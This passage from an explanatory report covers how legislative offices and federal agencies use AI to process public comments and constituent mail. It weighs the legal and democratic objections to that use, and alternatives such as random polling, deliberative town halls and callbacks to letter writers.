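Sorting can also make forgery more effective if staff rank the groups by size. Someone who sends 200 forged letters about innovation could put that theme at the top of the list, and a tidy chart might look more convincing than the letters themselves. Neblo, who studies public deliberation at Ohio State University, warned the subcommittee that badly designed systems could favour "the loudest or most automated voices". An office should therefore check a sample of the senders before it relies on the chart.

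### How federal agencies use it

Federal agencies have gone further than Congress. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said they had been using AI to analyse large numbers of public comments (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026).

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has worked on two tools. One groups similar comments by theme, and staff then read every comment, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*. The other uses generative AI to identify the position each comment takes on a proposed rule. This second tool builds on the CDC's earlier analysis of comments on a 2023 amendment to its foreign quarantine regulation. CDC staff had considered training a model on hand-labelled comments, but such a model might fail on the next rule because the comments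 would be about different issues. HHS's entry for the second tool, *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, lists documentation of the model's training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable, so outsiders can't tell how often it makes mistakes.

By August 2026 the CDC was using generative AI to label comments as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the Department of Transportation was using AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment (Lee, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). The department's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* describes analysing public feedback as part of "AI-assisted rulemaking", which it says will give innovators a faster path to market. The Environmental Protection Agency has said it may use AI to help read and respond to comments on some rules (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI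 in the endangerment repeal*). The National Law Review reports that one of the agency's regional offices has tested AI that summarises comments and drafts the responses.

Labels such as "support" and "oppose" can hide important differences. Someone who opposes an AI bill because it is too weak would get the same label as someone who wants no regulation at all. An agency must also answer any significant argument, even if only one person makes it. If software left one comment in twenty out of its summary, the totals for and against would barely change, but the agency might miss an argument that later persuades a court to strike down the rule.

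Staff can reduce this risk by using AI to find comments and then reading the comments themselves. An official interviewed for Erickson's (2026) study of comment processing described AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" for finding the right letter, not as a substitute for reading it. This saves less time than having AI summarize the comments, but a mistake does less harm.

### Legal and democratic objections

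Skerry (2026) argues in *Don't Believe the Hype* that a court reviewing a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act could ask an agency how it designed and prompted its AI tool and how staff checked the results. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* sets out a broader argument, which it describes as reasonable but untested, that an agency fails in its duties if its staff merely approve what a language model produced. The argument is strongest against agencies that let AI write the reasons for a rule. An agency that used AI only to sort comments, and then read them all, would be much safer.

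Courts can review only what they know about, and an agency's use of AI may be hard to see. An essay on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, describes a hypothetical housing department that uses AI to draft its replies to the public. The department could send more replies than usual, and more personal ones, and it might seem more responsive than ever. Environmental groups have asked the EPA to disclose any use of AI in its repeal of greenhouse gas rules, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). A student rights group has sued the Department of Education for similar information.

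Public Citizen, the consumer group that published Skerry's paper, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but it asks for disclosure and human checks because it expects agencies to use AI anyway. It also defends people's right to use AI to write comments and objects only to fraudulent comments. Skerry makes a weaker argument that large numbers of repetitive AI comments could cause "model collapse" in the software agencies use to read them. Model collapse happens when developers train a model on AI-generated text, and reading comments doesn't retrain the model.

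The democratic objection applies even if the software makes no mistakes. A constituent who sends a letter written by a chatbot may get a reply drafted by another, and perhaps nobody in the office will have thought about what the letter said. In a 2025 survey by Neblo, more than 40 per cent of those who had not contacted their representatives thought members of Congress didn't care about their concerns. Only 21 per cent of all respondents thought an AI chatbot on a member's website would be an effective way to communicate. Neblo accepts the use of AI to count opinions and handle routine requests, but only if staff spend the time they save talking to constituents.

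### Choosing whom to hear from

An office can avoid forged mail by choosing whom to contact. If it polls 400 residents at random, it can estimate support for an AI bill to within about 5 percentage points, and sending more letters doesn't change the result. The office can also ask residents how much they care, but answering "very much" takes no effort. Offices rarely pay for polls, though, and most state legislators ignored free ones.

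Neblo and colleagues have spent nearly two decades testing another method, the deliberative town hall. Ordinary town halls mostly attract people with strong opinions. For a deliberative town hall, the organisers individually invite a random sample of the whole constituency to an online meeting with their member of Congress. Participants get a personal link, and a moderator passes on their questions. The organisers survey them before the meeting and usually again about two weeks later, along with a control group that didn't take part.

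According to Neblo, people who had not been politically active prepared for the meetings and contributed more than those who already call their representative. Ninety-four per cent of participants called the meetings very valuable for democracy and said they would do another. Participants submitted more than 1,400 questions in the first round, and moderators didn't have to remove any for abuse. A national meeting with Representatives Derek Kilmer and William Timmons, one from each party, reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by as much as it had grown in 38 years. Neblo calls this the largest such fall documented. He measured it two weeks after the meeting, so it may not have lasted.

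These results come from the person who designed the meetings and wants Congress to hold more of them. The 94 per cent figure leaves out everyone who declined the invitation, and Neblo doesn't give their number in his testimony. The results are also mostly about constituents. Neblo told the subcommittee that every member who had taken part gained in trust, approval or votes, and one of his earlier papers reported that members of Congress had persuaded constituents in online town halls. That gives members a good reason to hold the meetings, but it isn't evidence that they learned anything or changed how they voted. According to Neblo, similar events in Chile on a new constitution did lead legislators to pursue a pension policy that participants had come to support, although voters rejected the constitution.

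The design solves the identity problem quite well. Someone could pass their link to a friend, but a forger can't send a thousand extra people. It restores less information about who cares most, because a random sample includes many people who had never thought about the subject, but a member can hear what ordinary constituents think after an hour of discussion. That could be especially useful for questions poorly suited to letters, such as whether government evaluators or independent organisations should test AI models.

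The main obstacle to deliberative town halls is the office's time. Neblo said that members who had held them found them valuable but lacked the resources to continue. People who work in the evening or have a poor internet connection may also miss out. Neblo's team is building a platform with captions and support for 14 languages, which would remove only some of these barriers.

### Who gains if offices rely on meetings

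Offices that stop trusting mail will probably give more weight to ordinary meetings, which staff already value more than mail. A meeting shows who the visitors are and that they cared enough to come. But attending one is much easier for a company with an office in Washington than for a night-shift worker in Albany, who would lose a day's pay.

Existing patterns suggest the shift would help wealthy groups most. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, senior congressional officials made themselves more available to donors than to constituents, and British ministers have met the AI industry far more often than ControlAI. Organisations can also pay to fill a hearing room, as the oil industry's supporters showed in Baton Rouge.

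Organisation matters separately from money. ControlAI won dozens of supporters in Parliament with a very small staff and no initial contacts. A small group willing to do the work can get meetings, especially with backbenchers and state legislators. People who belong to no group are the most likely to lose out, because a letter was their easiest way to be heard.

An office could use letters to decide whom to call. Suppose 300 people write about an AI bill, and each week an aide phones ten of them, chosen at random, for ten minutes each. The calls would take less than two hours a week. The aide would learn whether those people had really written, what they knew and how much the subject mattered to them, regardless of how much help they had with the letter. A chatbot could still prepare someone for the call, and a few people would refuse to talk. But the office would do most of the extra work,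 so someone who finds writing hard would have the same chance of a call as a retired lawyer.
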